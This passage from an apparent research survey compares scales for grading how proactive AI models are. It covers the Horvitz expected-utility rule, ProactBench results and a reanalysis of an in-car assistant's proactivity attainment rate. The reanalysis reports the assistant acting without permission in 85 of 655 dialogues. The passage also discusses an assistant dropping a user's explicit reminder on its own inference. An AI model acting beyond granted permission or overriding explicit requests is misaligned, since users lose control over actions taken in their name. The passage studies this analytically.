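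On this scale, the step from reactive to proactive changes who starts a task, while the step from proactive to autonomous changes who approves it. An assistant that notices a need and deals with it on its own therefore counts as autonomous, even though it fits the usual definition of "proactive".

### Scales that leave out confirmation

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, grade household and factory robots by what people have not told them. The robot's rule for choosing its next action can draw on four things: the person's goal, the person's own way of pursuing that goal, the present state of the surroundings, and the history of what both have done. Writing these as *g*, *h*, *s* and *ξ*, the levels are:

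- **L0, reactive.** The robot chooses from (*g*, *h*, *s*, *ξ*). It knows everything relevant, as on a production line with a fixed sequence of steps.
- **L1, collaborative.** The robot chooses from (*g*, *s*, *ξ*). It knows that the job is to assemble a cabinet, but has to work out which part its partner will fit next.
- **L2, unprompted.** The robot chooses from (*s*, *ξ*). It has no stated goal and has to infer from past behaviour that someone will soon want breakfast.

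At higher levels, the robot has to infer more, which is close to Du and colleagues' idea of assumption. The definitions do not mention confirmation, so a robot that asks before watering the plants and one that waters them without asking are both at L2 if nobody mentioned the plants. L1 is also unusual because it counts a robot as proactive within a job that a person has ordered.

Even this scale has more than one dimension. A robot may or may not know which goal a person has now, and may or may not know how the person goes about each goal. That gives four combinations, but the three levels cover only three. They leave out the case where the robot knows how the person goes about each goal but not which goal they have now. Patel and Chernova describe existing methods that assume this case, and class them as partial solutions to L2.

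Bui and Evangelopoulos grade coding agents by how they decide whether to intervene. They start from a principle that Horvitz set out in 1999 for software that shares the initiative with its user. The agent should choose the action *a* with the largest value of

*E*[*U*(*o*; *θ*)] − *Cost*(*s*, *a*; *θ*)

Here *U* is how useful the outcome *o* would be to the developer, *Cost* is the cost of interrupting in situation *s*, and *θ* is what the agent has learned about this developer. If no message is worth the interruption, the best action is silence. The level depends on how much of this calculation the agent performs:

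- **Level 1, reactive.** The agent runs only when the developer starts it.
- **Level 2, scheduled.** The agent runs at set times or after predefined events. It may filter and rank its findings, but it has not learned when this developer is worth interrupting.
- **Level 3, situation-aware.** The agent watches events continuously, weighs usefulness against interruption, treats silence as an option, and adjusts to the developer's responses.

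An agent at a higher level makes better-informed judgements about when to speak, but it isn't permitted to do more. It can notify, question, draft or stay silent, so it could reach the top level without ever changing the code by itself. Level 3 also requires several abilities at once. An older office assistant called CALO weighed the benefits and drawbacks of stepping in, but according to Kraus and colleagues it chose its level using hand-written thresholds. If those thresholds stayed fixed, CALO fell between Levels 2 and 3.

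Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, presents "How much should the system do?" and "When and why should it act?" as separate topics with separate theories. Kraus and colleagues' four actions and Zepf and colleagues' five levels describe how much the system does, while Bui and Evangelopoulos's levels describe when and why it acts.

### The cancelled train

Suppose a rail operator cancels tomorrow's 7:40 train at two in the morning. An assistant with access to the user's ticket sees the notice, books the next train and tells the user, who can undo the booking. Nobody asked it to watch for cancellations. The table applies each scale to this case and a version in which the assistant asks before booking.

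| Scale | What a higher level means | Books, then tells the user | Asks before booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isbell and Pierce | The system takes over more of the decision | Full automation, the highest of five points | Suggestion |
| Kraus and colleagues | More interference in the user's choice | Intervention, the highest of four levels | Suggestion |
| Peng and colleagues | Stronger assumptions and less checking | High | Medium |
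| Meurisch and colleagues | The system starts, then also needs no consent | Autonomous | Proactive |
| Du and colleagues | Stronger assumptions, then more autonomy | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Zepf and colleagues | The user has less to do | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Patel and Chernova | The system has been told less | L2, the highest of three levels | L2 |
| Bui and Evangelopoulos | Better judgement about when to intervene | Level 2 or 3 | Level 2 or 3 |

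Most of the scales put the booking at the top because the assistant acts directly on its inference. Asking the user first lowers the level on six of the scales but does not change it on the other two, which do not include consent as a criterion.

The user's ability to undo the booking is harder to place. Zepf and colleagues' Level 3 requires that the user can stop the act beforehand, so a booking that the user can only reverse afterwards belongs at Level 4. If the assistant sent a message at 2:00 saying it would book at 2:10, it would formally drop to Level 3, but the user would sleep through the warning. Free cancellation until seven would give the user far more control, but none of the eight scales has a level that depends on whether the user can get the money back.

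Zepf and colleagues consider the consequences of an act separately. They list twelve characteristics of a function, including urgency, privacy and safety risk, that may affect how much autonomy it should have. In the train example, the assistant has more reason to book at night if the remaining seats may sell out, and more reason to wait if the fare is non-refundable.

On Patel and Chernova's scale, the level depends on what counts as telling the assistant the goal. If the user had said the evening before, "Get me to Leeds by ten tomorrow", the assistant would know the goal and the case would drop to L1, even though the assistant would still book the same train and send the same message.

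Placing an agent on Bui and Evangelopoulos's scale requires knowing more than that it made the booking. An agent that runs whenever a cancellation notice arrives is at Level 2. If it also weighed the value of an immediate message against the user's sleep, held the message until half past six, and had learned to do so from earlier responses, it would be at Level 3. Buying a ticket isn't one of the four actions they consider. The closest is a draft, which would leave the purchase to the user.

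Suppose instead that the user had set a rule months ago: "If my train is cancelled, book the next one." The booking is then a delayed command, like a scheduled reminder. By Tang and colleagues' definition, the assistant makes no proactive decision, because the rule fully determines the action. But it stays at Level 4 on Zepf and colleagues' scale, so removing the initiative doesn't change its level there, just as removing the autonomy didn't change its level on Patel and Chernova's scale.

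### One ladder or several dimensions

Renumbering levels or adding finer steps cannot reconcile all these scales, because some rank the same two assistants in opposite orders. For example, one assistant might switch on the air conditioning when the user says "I'm feeling hot", while another speaks first and asks whether to set it to 25 degrees. Du and colleagues place the first at Level 3 and the second at Level 4. Kraus and colleagues' scale ranks the first higher because it intervenes, while the second only suggests. Zepf and colleagues' levels and Meurisch and colleagues' classes also rank the first higher.

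There are still good practical reasons to want a single ladder. Du and colleagues could pass one number to a language model to retrieve the instructions for that level, and a driver can choose among five settings. Separate dimensions multiply quickly. Oh and colleagues describe proactive help along five, including these four:

- whether the help concerns the current task or a separate one;
- whether the user needs it now, later in the same session, or after the session;
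- whether a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review prompts the agent to look for useful work;
- whether the agent prepares material, suggests something or executes it.

These four alone allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. The train booking, for example, is a separate task, needed after the session, prompted by an outside event, and executed. This description is informative, but 54 combinations are too many to offer users in a menu and too many for most experiments to compare.

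This objection is a reason not to use every dimension at once, but it is weak against using two. Du and colleagues' grid has six cells, only one more than the five levels on their scale, and anyone who can choose among five levels can answer "How much may the assistant guess?" and "Must the assistant ask first?"

One number can describe both assumption and autonomy, as on Peng and colleagues' scale, only if the two always rise together. Arguably they should in a well-designed assistant, which would act more freely as it became surer of what the user wants. Kraus and colleagues suggest that a system that is very sure of the user's intention might provide information without prompting the user first. But a scale also has to describe assistants that don't follow this design advice. Users would particularly want to identify an assistant that spends money on a weak guess, and a single ladder has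 no place for it. An assistant may also be certain and still right to ask, for instance before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

The ladder's order is easier to justify when the task stays the same. An assistant can suggest a train, book it if the user approves, book it unless the user vetoes it, or book it without consulting the user, and each step leaves the user with less to do. People seem to understand that order. Zepf and colleagues let 126 people choose one or more suitable levels for each of 14 car functions, and only 30 of the 1,764 answers left out a level between two chosen ones. The figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because an answer with a single level cannot skip one.

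Separate dimensions are most useful when something goes wrong. An assistant might make a faulty assumption and book a train for a user who had already arranged a lift. It might take too much autonomy and book the right train for a user who wanted to approve the fare. Or it might get both right but choose a bad time to report the booking, waking the user at two in the morning. On Du and colleagues' scale, all three are failures at Level 5. Lowering the assistant to Level 4 would let the user who cared about the fare approve it, but the user with the lift would still get an unwanted question, and the sleeping user would still be woken, this time to answer a question.

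Dimensions also give proper weight to help that involves no action. Kaur and colleagues are interested in agents that point out gaps in what a user knows, including questions the user would not have thought to ask. Such an agent may need to infer a lot, but it would usually rank as a notification on Kraus and colleagues' scale, just above doing nothing.

A single scale is therefore defensible for one function at a time, provided the trigger and the inference stay fixed and only the user's part in the decision changes. Comparing whole assistants requires at least two grades, one for assumption and one for autonomy, with a note of the trigger where it varies. Permission needs its own record, as in Tang and colleagues' framework, because a user can withdraw it without changing what the assistant can infer.

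Du and colleagues' levels are useful as names for the cells of their grid, but the numbers are not quantities, so averaging them can be misleading. An assistant that behaves at Level 3 on half its trips and at Level 5 on the other half averages Level 4, but it acts on every trip, whereas a true Level 4 assistant always asks.

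## How a single suggestion, action or silence is classified

An assistant may book a train, ask about a meeting and then say nothing for the rest of the day. A single level of proactivity doesn't describe this mix well, so some researchers classify each act separately. They record what prompted the act, how far it went, what form it took and when in a conversation it came.

### Five dimensions

Oh and colleagues describe a proactive act along five dimensions, one more than the four in the previous section. The table applies these dimensions to two of their scenarios. In the first, an agent fixing a bug at the user's request finds a second defect and repairs it too. In the second, the agent reviews the user's unfinished paper while the user is busy coding, and notices that the paper needs an evaluation with human participants. The agent gathers the materials overnight and offers them the next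 morning.

| Dimension | Possible values | Extra code repair | Overnight preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | The current task or a separate one | Current task | Separate task |
| Anticipation horizon | The user needs the help now, later in the session, or after it | Now | After the session |
| Activation trigger | A user request, an outside event, or the agent's own review | User request | Agent's own review |
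| Processing timing | Interaction time or sleep time | Interaction time | Sleep time |
| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | Execute | Prepare, then suggest |

Oh and colleagues give most of these values themselves. The repair's horizon and the preparation's scope follow from their definitions.

The added dimension, processing timing, records whether the agent works during interaction time, when the user is working or pausing briefly, or during sleep time, the inactive periods in between. It differs from the anticipation horizon because an agent with spare computing power could have gathered the materials that afternoon, and the user would still have needed them the next day. The 30 participants in Oh and colleagues' study accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with work in progress, but accepted help produced in sleep time 97.8% of the time, even though it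 needed correcting in the morning.

This dimension doubles the possible combinations from 54 to 108, although some make no sense. For instance, help that the user needs right now cannot wait for sleep time.

The overnight case has two depths because the agent prepares at night and suggests in the morning. Coding these as two acts is clearer, since the agent might choose the right materials but present them at a bad moment.

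A full description needs a sixth entry for how much the agent assumes, which none of the five dimensions records. The agent can check for a second defect in a program by running the code, but whether a paper needs human participants is a matter of opinion, and the user may already have decided against including them.

### Notify, question, draft or stay silent

Bui and Evangelopoulos classify an act by what the developer receives. Suppose a coding agent learns that a library in the developer's project has a security flaw. The same fact could justify any of their four moves:

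- The agent **notifies** the developer if awareness is all that is needed, for example because another team handles upgrades.
- It asks a **question** if it lacks information about the developer's intentions, such as whether the project is about to drop the library anyway.
- It **drafts** a patch if the fix is unambiguous, and leaves the developer to review it.
- It **stays silent** if the project never uses the faulty part, or if the developer is dealing with an outage and the flaw can safely wait.

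Bui and Evangelopoulos also require each message to be based on evidence that a reviewer could trace, such as a file, a ticket or a log. This would help with the overnight preparation, because the user could see why the agent concluded that the paper needed participants.

Their moves only partly match Oh and colleagues' depths. A draft is a suggestion, but none of the four moves corresponds to executing a change. There are also no separate depths for notifications and questions, although a notification may need only a glance and a question needs an answer.

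How an assistant enters a conversation also affects how intrusive it seems. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that joins group discussions and points out errors. In one part of the experiment it spoke without asking, and in another it raised a hand and waited for permission. Ratings for "not intrusive" were 3.57 when it spoke without asking and 4.70 when it raised a hand, while ratings of its timing were about the same. The hand-raising part always came second, so the higher rating may be partly due to participants getting used to the agent.

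### Emergent, Critical and Recovery

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes can still be proactive in what it adds to a reply. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) classifies such additions by when they come in a conversation. It uses 198 synthetic dialogues of up to ten turns, in which a simulated user gradually reveals relevant details. A reply counts as proactive if it addresses a need that the conversation implies but the user has not stated.

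**Emergent** replies come in the first three turns and draw on a single detail. In one example, a user asks what goes into a design review package for a small streetscape and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. Qwen3.5-397B passed because it suggested marking the drawings as preliminary, logging the known issues and warning the client about possible delays. GPT-5.5 received partial credit because its reply mentioned the unfinished coordination but mostly gave the checklist the user requested.

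**Critical** replies come in turns four to seven and combine several details into a new conclusion. In one scenario, a shop worker asks for a one-page summary of eight weeks of cash and waste figures. The worker also has a 15-minute meeting with the manager next Wednesday, keeps notes on training colleagues, and has handled several shifts without calling for help. Together, these details suggest that the worker is about to ask for more responsibility, so a good assistant would offer to turn the summary into an argument to use in the meeting.

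**Recovery** replies come in turns eight to ten, after the user has signalled that the task is finished. For example, a user who has been preparing an event installation signs off by saying they plan to load the hatchback after work. Replying "Drive safe" adds nothing useful. A better reply recommends packing in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

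Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models in April 2026 on about 624 scored turns each. Newer models have since replaced several of them. The table shows how often four of the stronger models passed.

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

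Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the Recovery turns, even though a Recovery reply needs only one earlier detail and Harfi and colleagues held it to a lower standard than the other two types. Of the 1,079 Recovery failures they sorted from eight models, 45% repeated work the assistant had already delivered and 44% were generic closings.

Recovery scores also correlated less strongly with general ability, averaging 0.51 across six standard benchmarks, compared with 0.80 for Emergent and 0.86 for Critical. The 0.51 estimate is rough because it is based on only 16 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.71.

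The size of GPT-5.5's lead depends on which model is the judge. Harfi and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. On a sample of 50 dialogues, GPT-5.5 led the next model on Recovery by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. These scores give half credit for partial passes. GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges, so its first place is more trustworthy than the size of its lead.

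Harfi and colleagues conclude that models do badly on Recovery by default but could do better. In a separate study, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring rubric for each conversation and had it write new Recovery replies. People preferred these to its ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. This is good evidence that people like such additions, but weaker evidence that the model could have produced them without the rubric, because a rubric written for one conversation may contain much of the answer.

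*ProactBench* also cannot measure restraint after a task is finished. Every scored Recovery turn requires a useful addition, so a brief goodbye always fails, even though some users who say they are finished want only a goodbye.

### Acts that are hard to classify

A clarifying question can be reactive or proactive in Harfi and colleagues' scheme. They exclude clarification from proactivity altogether in their list of contributions, but elsewhere they call it reactive only when it asks for something the user has already supplied. Judged by its content, the question "Will the coordinator be back before the review?" is proactive to the extent that it raises a risk the user had not mentioned.

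A reminder that the user set long ago is a delayed command, but circumstances can change before it is due, which gives the assistant a chance to take initiative. Suppose a user sets a reminder in January to renew a gym membership in December, then leaves the gym in June. An assistant that delivers the reminder is reactive. If it adds "You cancelled this in June", the addition is proactive. Dropping the reminder without saying so would be much bolder, because the assistant would be using an inference to override an explicit request.

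Some advance instructions leave more to the assistant than a reminder does. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* reports a week-long trial in which 16 people set up AI writing partners and chose each partner's role and timing, a step the paper calls "prospective planning". The software then monitored the text and brought in a partner when support seemed useful. Each suggestion was still proactive because the writers had approved a kind of help but had not asked for that particular suggestion.

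Schemes differ in how they label work that an assistant prepares but never shows. For example, an agent might collect notes for a meeting that the organiser then cancels. Oh and colleagues would code this as an intervention at the "prepare" depth, while Bui and Evangelopoulos would code it as silence. Both labels are accurate, because the first describes the work and the second describes what reached the user. A rater who reads only the messages would miss the work, which would be a serious gap if the agent had opened private files to collect the notes.

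Silence after the assistant has noticed a need is the hardest case to classify, because the user can't tell it from a failure to notice. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) treat deliberately withholding an intervention as part of proactivity, as do Bui and Evangelopoulos. A log of the agent's decisions can show that it considered speaking, but classifying the silence as restraint or a missed need also requires judging whether help would have been worthwhile at that moment.

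Whether an assistant should speak or stay silent can change within seconds. Andrist and colleagues study assistants that use a mixed-reality headset to guide people through physical tasks, such as binding a notebook. Giving the next instruction too early can cause mistakes, and giving it too late wastes time. Silence may be right while the user is still lining up the pages but wrong once the pages are in place.

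### Horvitz's rule

Bui and Evangelopoulos's levels are based on a principle from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which is that an assistant should act unprompted only when the expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected downside. Both depend on how likely the user is to want the help.

Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and helped schedule meetings. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

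If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of a move is

*EU* = *p* × (utility if the user wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if the user does not)

The assistant calculates the expected utility of each move and picks the move with the highest. The utilities below are illustrative. Acting has the highest utility if the user wants help and the lowest if they don't. Asking is less useful than acting when the user wants help, because they have to answer, but it does less harm when they don't want help.

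| Move | User wants help | User does not | *EU* at *p* = 0.1 | *EU* at *p* = 0.5 | *EU* at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | **0.75** |
| Ask | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.20 | **0.20** | 0.60 |
| Stay silent | −0.2 | 0 | **−0.02** | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The best choice changes where two options have equal expected utility. Asking has an expected utility of 0.7*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.3, and silence has an expected utility of −0.2*p*, so the two are equal at *p* = 0.25. Acting has an expected utility of *p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* − 1.5, which equals that of asking at *p* = 0.8. The assistant should therefore stay silent when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

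An assistant that could not ask questions would have a single threshold between staying silent and acting, at about 0.56. It would stay silent in some cases where a question would have uncovered a real need, and act in others where a question would have prevented a mistake. Most of the value of asking is in the middle range around this threshold.

Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, while this example uses negative numbers to make the losses easier to see. The thresholds are the same either way, because adding 1.5 to every utility and dividing the result by 2.5 would put them all between 0 and 1 without changing the best move at any probability.

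LookOut also had ways to reduce the harm of a wrong guess. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user find the day. If the user ignored its question, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could also turn off automatic help and have LookOut show a small red tick when it would otherwise have acted. Hovering over its icon then displayed its suggestion.

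Horvitz also considered timing, because even welcome help can come too soon. He recorded how long people spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

### One assistant at several levels

An assistant that follows Horvitz's rule will show different levels of proactivity at different moments, even if its settings stay the same. With the utilities above, it stays silent when *p* is 0.1, asks at 0.5 and acts at 0.9. On Kraus and colleagues' scale, these responses count as no action, a suggestion and an intervention.

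The level can also change while the probability stays the same. Suppose the user is giving a presentation, which lowers the utility of any unwanted intervention by 0.6, to −0.9 for a question and −2.1 for an act. The threshold for asking rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while the threshold for acting stays at 0.8. If *p* is 0.4, the assistant would ask on a quiet morning but stay silent during the presentation.

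Urgency, by contrast, lowers the threshold for asking. If missing a need has a utility of −1 instead of −0.2, perhaps because the last seats on a train are about to sell out, the assistant should ask once the probability of the need reaches 0.15. The threshold for acting rises when a mistake would have worse consequences. An unwanted non-refundable ticket might have a utility of −6, which puts the threshold at 0.95. An assistant that is 90% sure should then book a refundable ticket but ask about a non-refundable one.

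A user's preferences can also change during a task. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, gives the example of someone who welcomes detailed guidance while learning and later prefers occasional reminders. It warns against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference. Someone who waves away a suggestion during a presentation may want it an hour later.

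A fixed proactivity level is therefore most useful as a limit. A user might set "suggest" as the highest level for payments and "execute" for calendar entries, and the assistant could do less when the situation called for it. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application. Such an agent can still have a single level on Bui and Evangelopoulos's three-level scale, because the scale grades how the agent decides, which stays the same when its actions vary.

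### Where the utilities come from

Users cannot easily specify these utilities, such as how many unwanted questions are as bad as one missed need, and their answers would change with their mood and workload. The assistant's probability estimate may also be wrong. If it estimates a 0.9 probability that users want help when they want it only 60% of the time, it will act in many cases where it should ask.

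The objection is weaker when the probability is very high or very low. At *p* = 0.1, silence is better than asking as long as the penalty for an unwanted question is above 0.1, a third of the figure in the example. At *p* = 0.9, acting is better than asking as long as the penalty for an unwanted act is below 3, twice the figure in the example. In these cases, a rough guess at the utilities is good enough. Closer to the thresholds, a small change in the assumed penalty can change the decision.

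Horvitz's LookOut let users enter their own utilities or simply choose how sure the program had to be before it asked or acted. Choosing a threshold is much easier than filling in a table of utilities, but it still implies values for them. In the example, an unwanted action does 1.2 more harm than an unwanted question. If the other values stay the same, raising the threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.9 implies a difference of 2.7. Most users would not realise that such a small change more than doubles the difference in harm.

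*PRISM* (2026) applies a more recent version of the rule to agents built on language models. The agent intervenes only when the estimated chance that the user will accept exceeds a threshold derived from the penalties assigned to errors. The same penalties are used in training and in operation, so the agent's behaviour is consistent with them. *PRISM* reports fewer false alarms than comparison systems that caught the same share of needs. However, a designer still has to choose the penalties, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of benefit because people sometimes accept suggestions that turn out to be useless.

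In a narrow task, researchers can measure some of what they would otherwise have to guess. Andrist and colleagues score an assistant by how much of the possible time saving it achieves, and strictly penalize instructions that come too early. For group chats, *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) keeps the agent's contribution fixed and compares the agent's timing with the participants' judgements. This avoids having to quantify how disruptive an interruption is, which is useful when a message may be welcome to one person and distract four others.

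An's 2026 survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* accepts the objection and treats it as the field's main obstacle. It covers always-on assistants, such as smart glasses, and organises the research around Horvitz's comparison of benefit and cost. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers developed careful models of interruption cost, but their assistants could do little. The agents built since 2024 are capable, but their designers each account for only part of the cost. Some penalise false alarms, for example, while others consider mental load, social awkwardness or computing power.

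An argues that better evaluation has to come first, and points to mobile health apps as a model. Such an app can randomly vary whether it sends a prompt at a given moment, then measure a validated short-term outcome. An exercise app could compare how far people walk with and without a prompt, and use the difference to estimate how useful the prompt was. An assistant that helps with everything from email to cooking has no equivalent outcome, so developers lack a trustworthy reward for training it when to speak.

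As a remedy, An proposes a benchmark that sets an explicit penalty for interruptions, so that researchers can at least see and dispute the number. In an initial check on 131.5 hours of labelled material, its metrics distinguished several reference policies. However, the labels were seeded for the check, so it does not establish that the penalty matches the burden of an interruption on a real user.

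## The proactivity attainment rate

The proactivity attainment rate, devised by Du and colleagues, measures how often an assistant shows the level of proactivity its designer specified. This is easier to check than whether an unprompted act was worth doing, which depends on benefits and drawbacks that are hard to measure. Du and colleagues instructed an in-car assistant to show one of the five levels on their scale, had people rate the resulting dialogues, and calculated the share rated at the instructed level. The assistant only obeys commands at Level 1, responds to a remark by asking (Level 2) or acting (Level 3), and uses the driver's history to ask (Level 4) or act (Level 5).

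The rates ranged from 78% to 90%. The assistant ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, so these rates are now of historical interest. The method is still relevant because anyone who gives an assistant a proactivity setting needs a way to check that it works.

### Instructing the assistant

Du and colleagues call their method "Rewrite + ReAct + Reflect". In the rewrite step, the model turned a casual remark into an explicit request. For example, "The smell in the car is a bit pungent" became "Activate the car's fresh air circulation mode". The software picked a few worked examples from 216 stored pairs, based on their similarity to the driver's remark, and included them in the prompt.

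ReAct is an existing technique in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling functions. One of this assistant's two functions searched a database for relevant facts, such as the available songs. The other took a level number and returned a description of how to behave at that level.

In the reflect step, the model checked its draft answer against the level and wrote a new one if the draft did not match. Du and colleagues added this step because they expected the long prompt to make the model lose track of its instructions.

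The rewrite step may have interfered with the other steps. Once the model has turned "It's so hot" into "Please turn on the air conditioning", it has already inferred what the driver wants, and it then works from what looks like a command. This could help explain why the assistant sometimes acted when it should have asked. Du and colleagues offer other explanations for the misses: the wording of the instructions and the choice and order of the examples.

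### Queries and raters

Du and colleagues built the queries from an existing dataset of in-car conversations about weather, calendars and navigation. They added car functions, road conditions and driver profiles, and used gpt-3.5-turbo to fill in the database entries. The result was 1,302 queries, such as "Play me a funk-style song." The same model simulated the driver, who could only accept or decline help and answer the assistant's questions.

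Three experts who had not written the paper, two in computer science and one in human-computer interaction, then rated every dialogue independently. They gave a 0 if the assistant had failed the task, and otherwise a number from 1 to 5 for the level it had shown. Du and colleagues used the majority rating and discarded the 27 dialogues on which all three ratings differed, leaving 1,275.

Losing only 2% of the dialogues this way is weaker evidence of good agreement than it may seem, because three raters will always produce a majority if they are choosing between only two plausible levels, such as Level 2 and Level 3. Du and colleagues do not report an agreement statistic, how many majorities were two to one, or whether the raters knew the instructed level.

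*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports agreement in more detail for a related task. Three students read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on seven. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can probably agree more easily on what an assistant did than on what it should do, so the raters of the in-car dialogues may well have agreed more.

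### The formula

Du and colleagues define the rate as

*Rate* = [Σ *I*(*C* = *n*) / *N*] × 100%

Here *n* is a level from 1 to 5, *C* is the rating of a dialogue, and *N* is the number of queries. *I* is 1 if the rating equals *n* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of dialogues rated *n*.

The formula for the proactivity attainment rate comes from a safety test. In *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a language model as the judge to calculate the share of another model's responses that were safe. A yes-or-no verdict suits that purpose because a safe response is always the desired one, and a response can only miss by being unsafe. With five levels of proactivity, an assistant can miss by a little or a lot, and by doing too much or too little, but the formula counts every miss the same.

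The formula also does not mention the instructed level, although the results depend on it. A clearer version for level *n* would be

*Aₙ* = (dialogues instructed at *n* and rated *n*) / (completed dialogues instructed at *n*) × 100%

The word "completed" is not in the original definition, but the published results fit only if the calculation left out failed tasks.

### Results

Each row of the table shows how the raters judged the dialogues at one instructed level. The figures in bold are the attainment rates.

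| Instructed level | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **87.88%** | 0% | 12.12% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.32% | **78.25%** | 15.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.18% | 16.57% | **82.25%** | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | **90.12%** | 9.88% |
| 5 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0% | 17.79% | **81.13%** |

Every row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, which leaves no percentage for dialogues rated 0. But Du and colleagues also report that the assistant completed only 93.72% of its tasks, so some dialogues must have received a 0.

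The number of missing dialogues can be worked out from the percentages. Level 1 had 210 dialogues, but no whole number out of 210 gives 87.88%. The largest total that fits is 198, with 174 dialogues on target and 24 rated Level 3. The same method gives 285 dialogues at Level 2, 169 at Level 3, 172 at Level 4 and 371 at Level 5. Smaller totals would also fit at Levels 1 and 4, but the largest totals for the five levels add up to 1,195, which is 93.7% of 1,275 and agrees with the reported success rate.

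The table below is reconstructed from those totals and does not appear in the paper by Du and colleagues. An overshoot is a rating above the instructed level, and an undershoot is a rating below it.

| Instructed level | Dialogues | Failed tasks | On target | Overshoots | Undershoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 12 | 174 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 301 | 16 | 223 | 44 | 18 |
| 3 | 179 | 10 | 139 | 0 | 30 |
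| 4 | 177 | 5 | 155 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 408 | 37 | 301 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 1,275 | 80 | 992 | 85 | 118 |

The assistant was therefore on target in 83.0% of the dialogues in which it completed the task, and in 77.8% of all dialogues. The first figure is better for judging whether the model followed the level instruction. The second is closer to what a driver would experience, and the original formula would also give this figure if *N* included every rated query.

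Including the failures lowers the rate most at Level 5, from 81.1% to 73.8%. The assistant failed 9.1% of its tasks there, compared with 5.0% at the other four levels combined. With failures included, the attainment rate is above 78% only at Levels 1 and 4, although Du and colleagues describe it as above 78% at every level.

Each published rate has a sampling error of about four to six percentage points either way. The gap between Levels 2 and 4 is therefore probably real, but the gap between Levels 3 and 5 is too small to show which was easier for the model.

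### The effect of the reflect step

Without the reflect step, the rates for Levels 1 to 5 were 84.90%, 77.92%, 80.12%, 87.69% and 80.83%. Adding the step raised each rate by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Averaged over the 1,195 completed dialogues, the gain is about 1.3 points, or roughly 16 dialogues.

All five rates rose, which would happen only about one time in 32 if the step had no effect. But each gain is within sampling error, and Du and colleagues report no significance test, so their conclusion that the results confirm the step's effectiveness is too strong.

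One of the comparison figures also doesn't fit the number of dialogues. Without the reflect step, 0.08% of the Level 4 dialogues reportedly received a rating of 3. That is about one dialogue in 1,250, but only 177 dialogues ran at Level 4. Either the comparison used a much larger set of dialogues, or the figure is wrong.

The gain at Level 1 came entirely from removing needless questions, which fell from 3.01% of dialogues to none. The share in which the assistant acted on its own guess stayed at about 12%, possibly because the prompt told the model to regenerate an answer if it "falls short" of the level, which could be taken to mean only too little initiative. At Level 4, though, unapproved acts fell from 12.23% to 9.88%, so the step may have restrained the assistant a little there.

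### Asking and acting

In 155 of the 203 completed dialogues that missed their level, the model mixed up Levels 2 and 3 or Levels 4 and 5, asking when it should have acted or the reverse. So the model usually assumed about as much as it should have, and most of its errors were about whether to ask permission.

In 61 of the 155 dialogues, the assistant acted when its instructions told it to ask, and in the other 94 it asked when they told it to act. The attainment rate weights both errors equally, although an unapproved action usually does more harm than a needless question.

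Suppose two assistants are instructed to behave at Level 4, and each misses that level in 17 of 172 dialogues. The first acts without permission in all 17. The second waits for the driver to complain about something and then asks, which is Level 2 behaviour. Both have an attainment rate of 90.12%, but only the first did anything the driver had not agreed to.

Splitting the misses into overshoots and undershoots solves this problem and needs no new data. In the reconstructed results, all 85 overshoots ended at Level 3 or Level 5, the two levels at which the assistant acts on a guess without asking first. They all occurred in dialogues intended for Levels 1, 2 and 4, where the assistant should have asked or done only what the driver requested. The assistant therefore exceeded its permission in 85 of the 655 completed dialogues at those levels, or 13.0%. None of the misses were between Levels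 3 and 4, so the split doesn't depend on the disputed order of those two levels.

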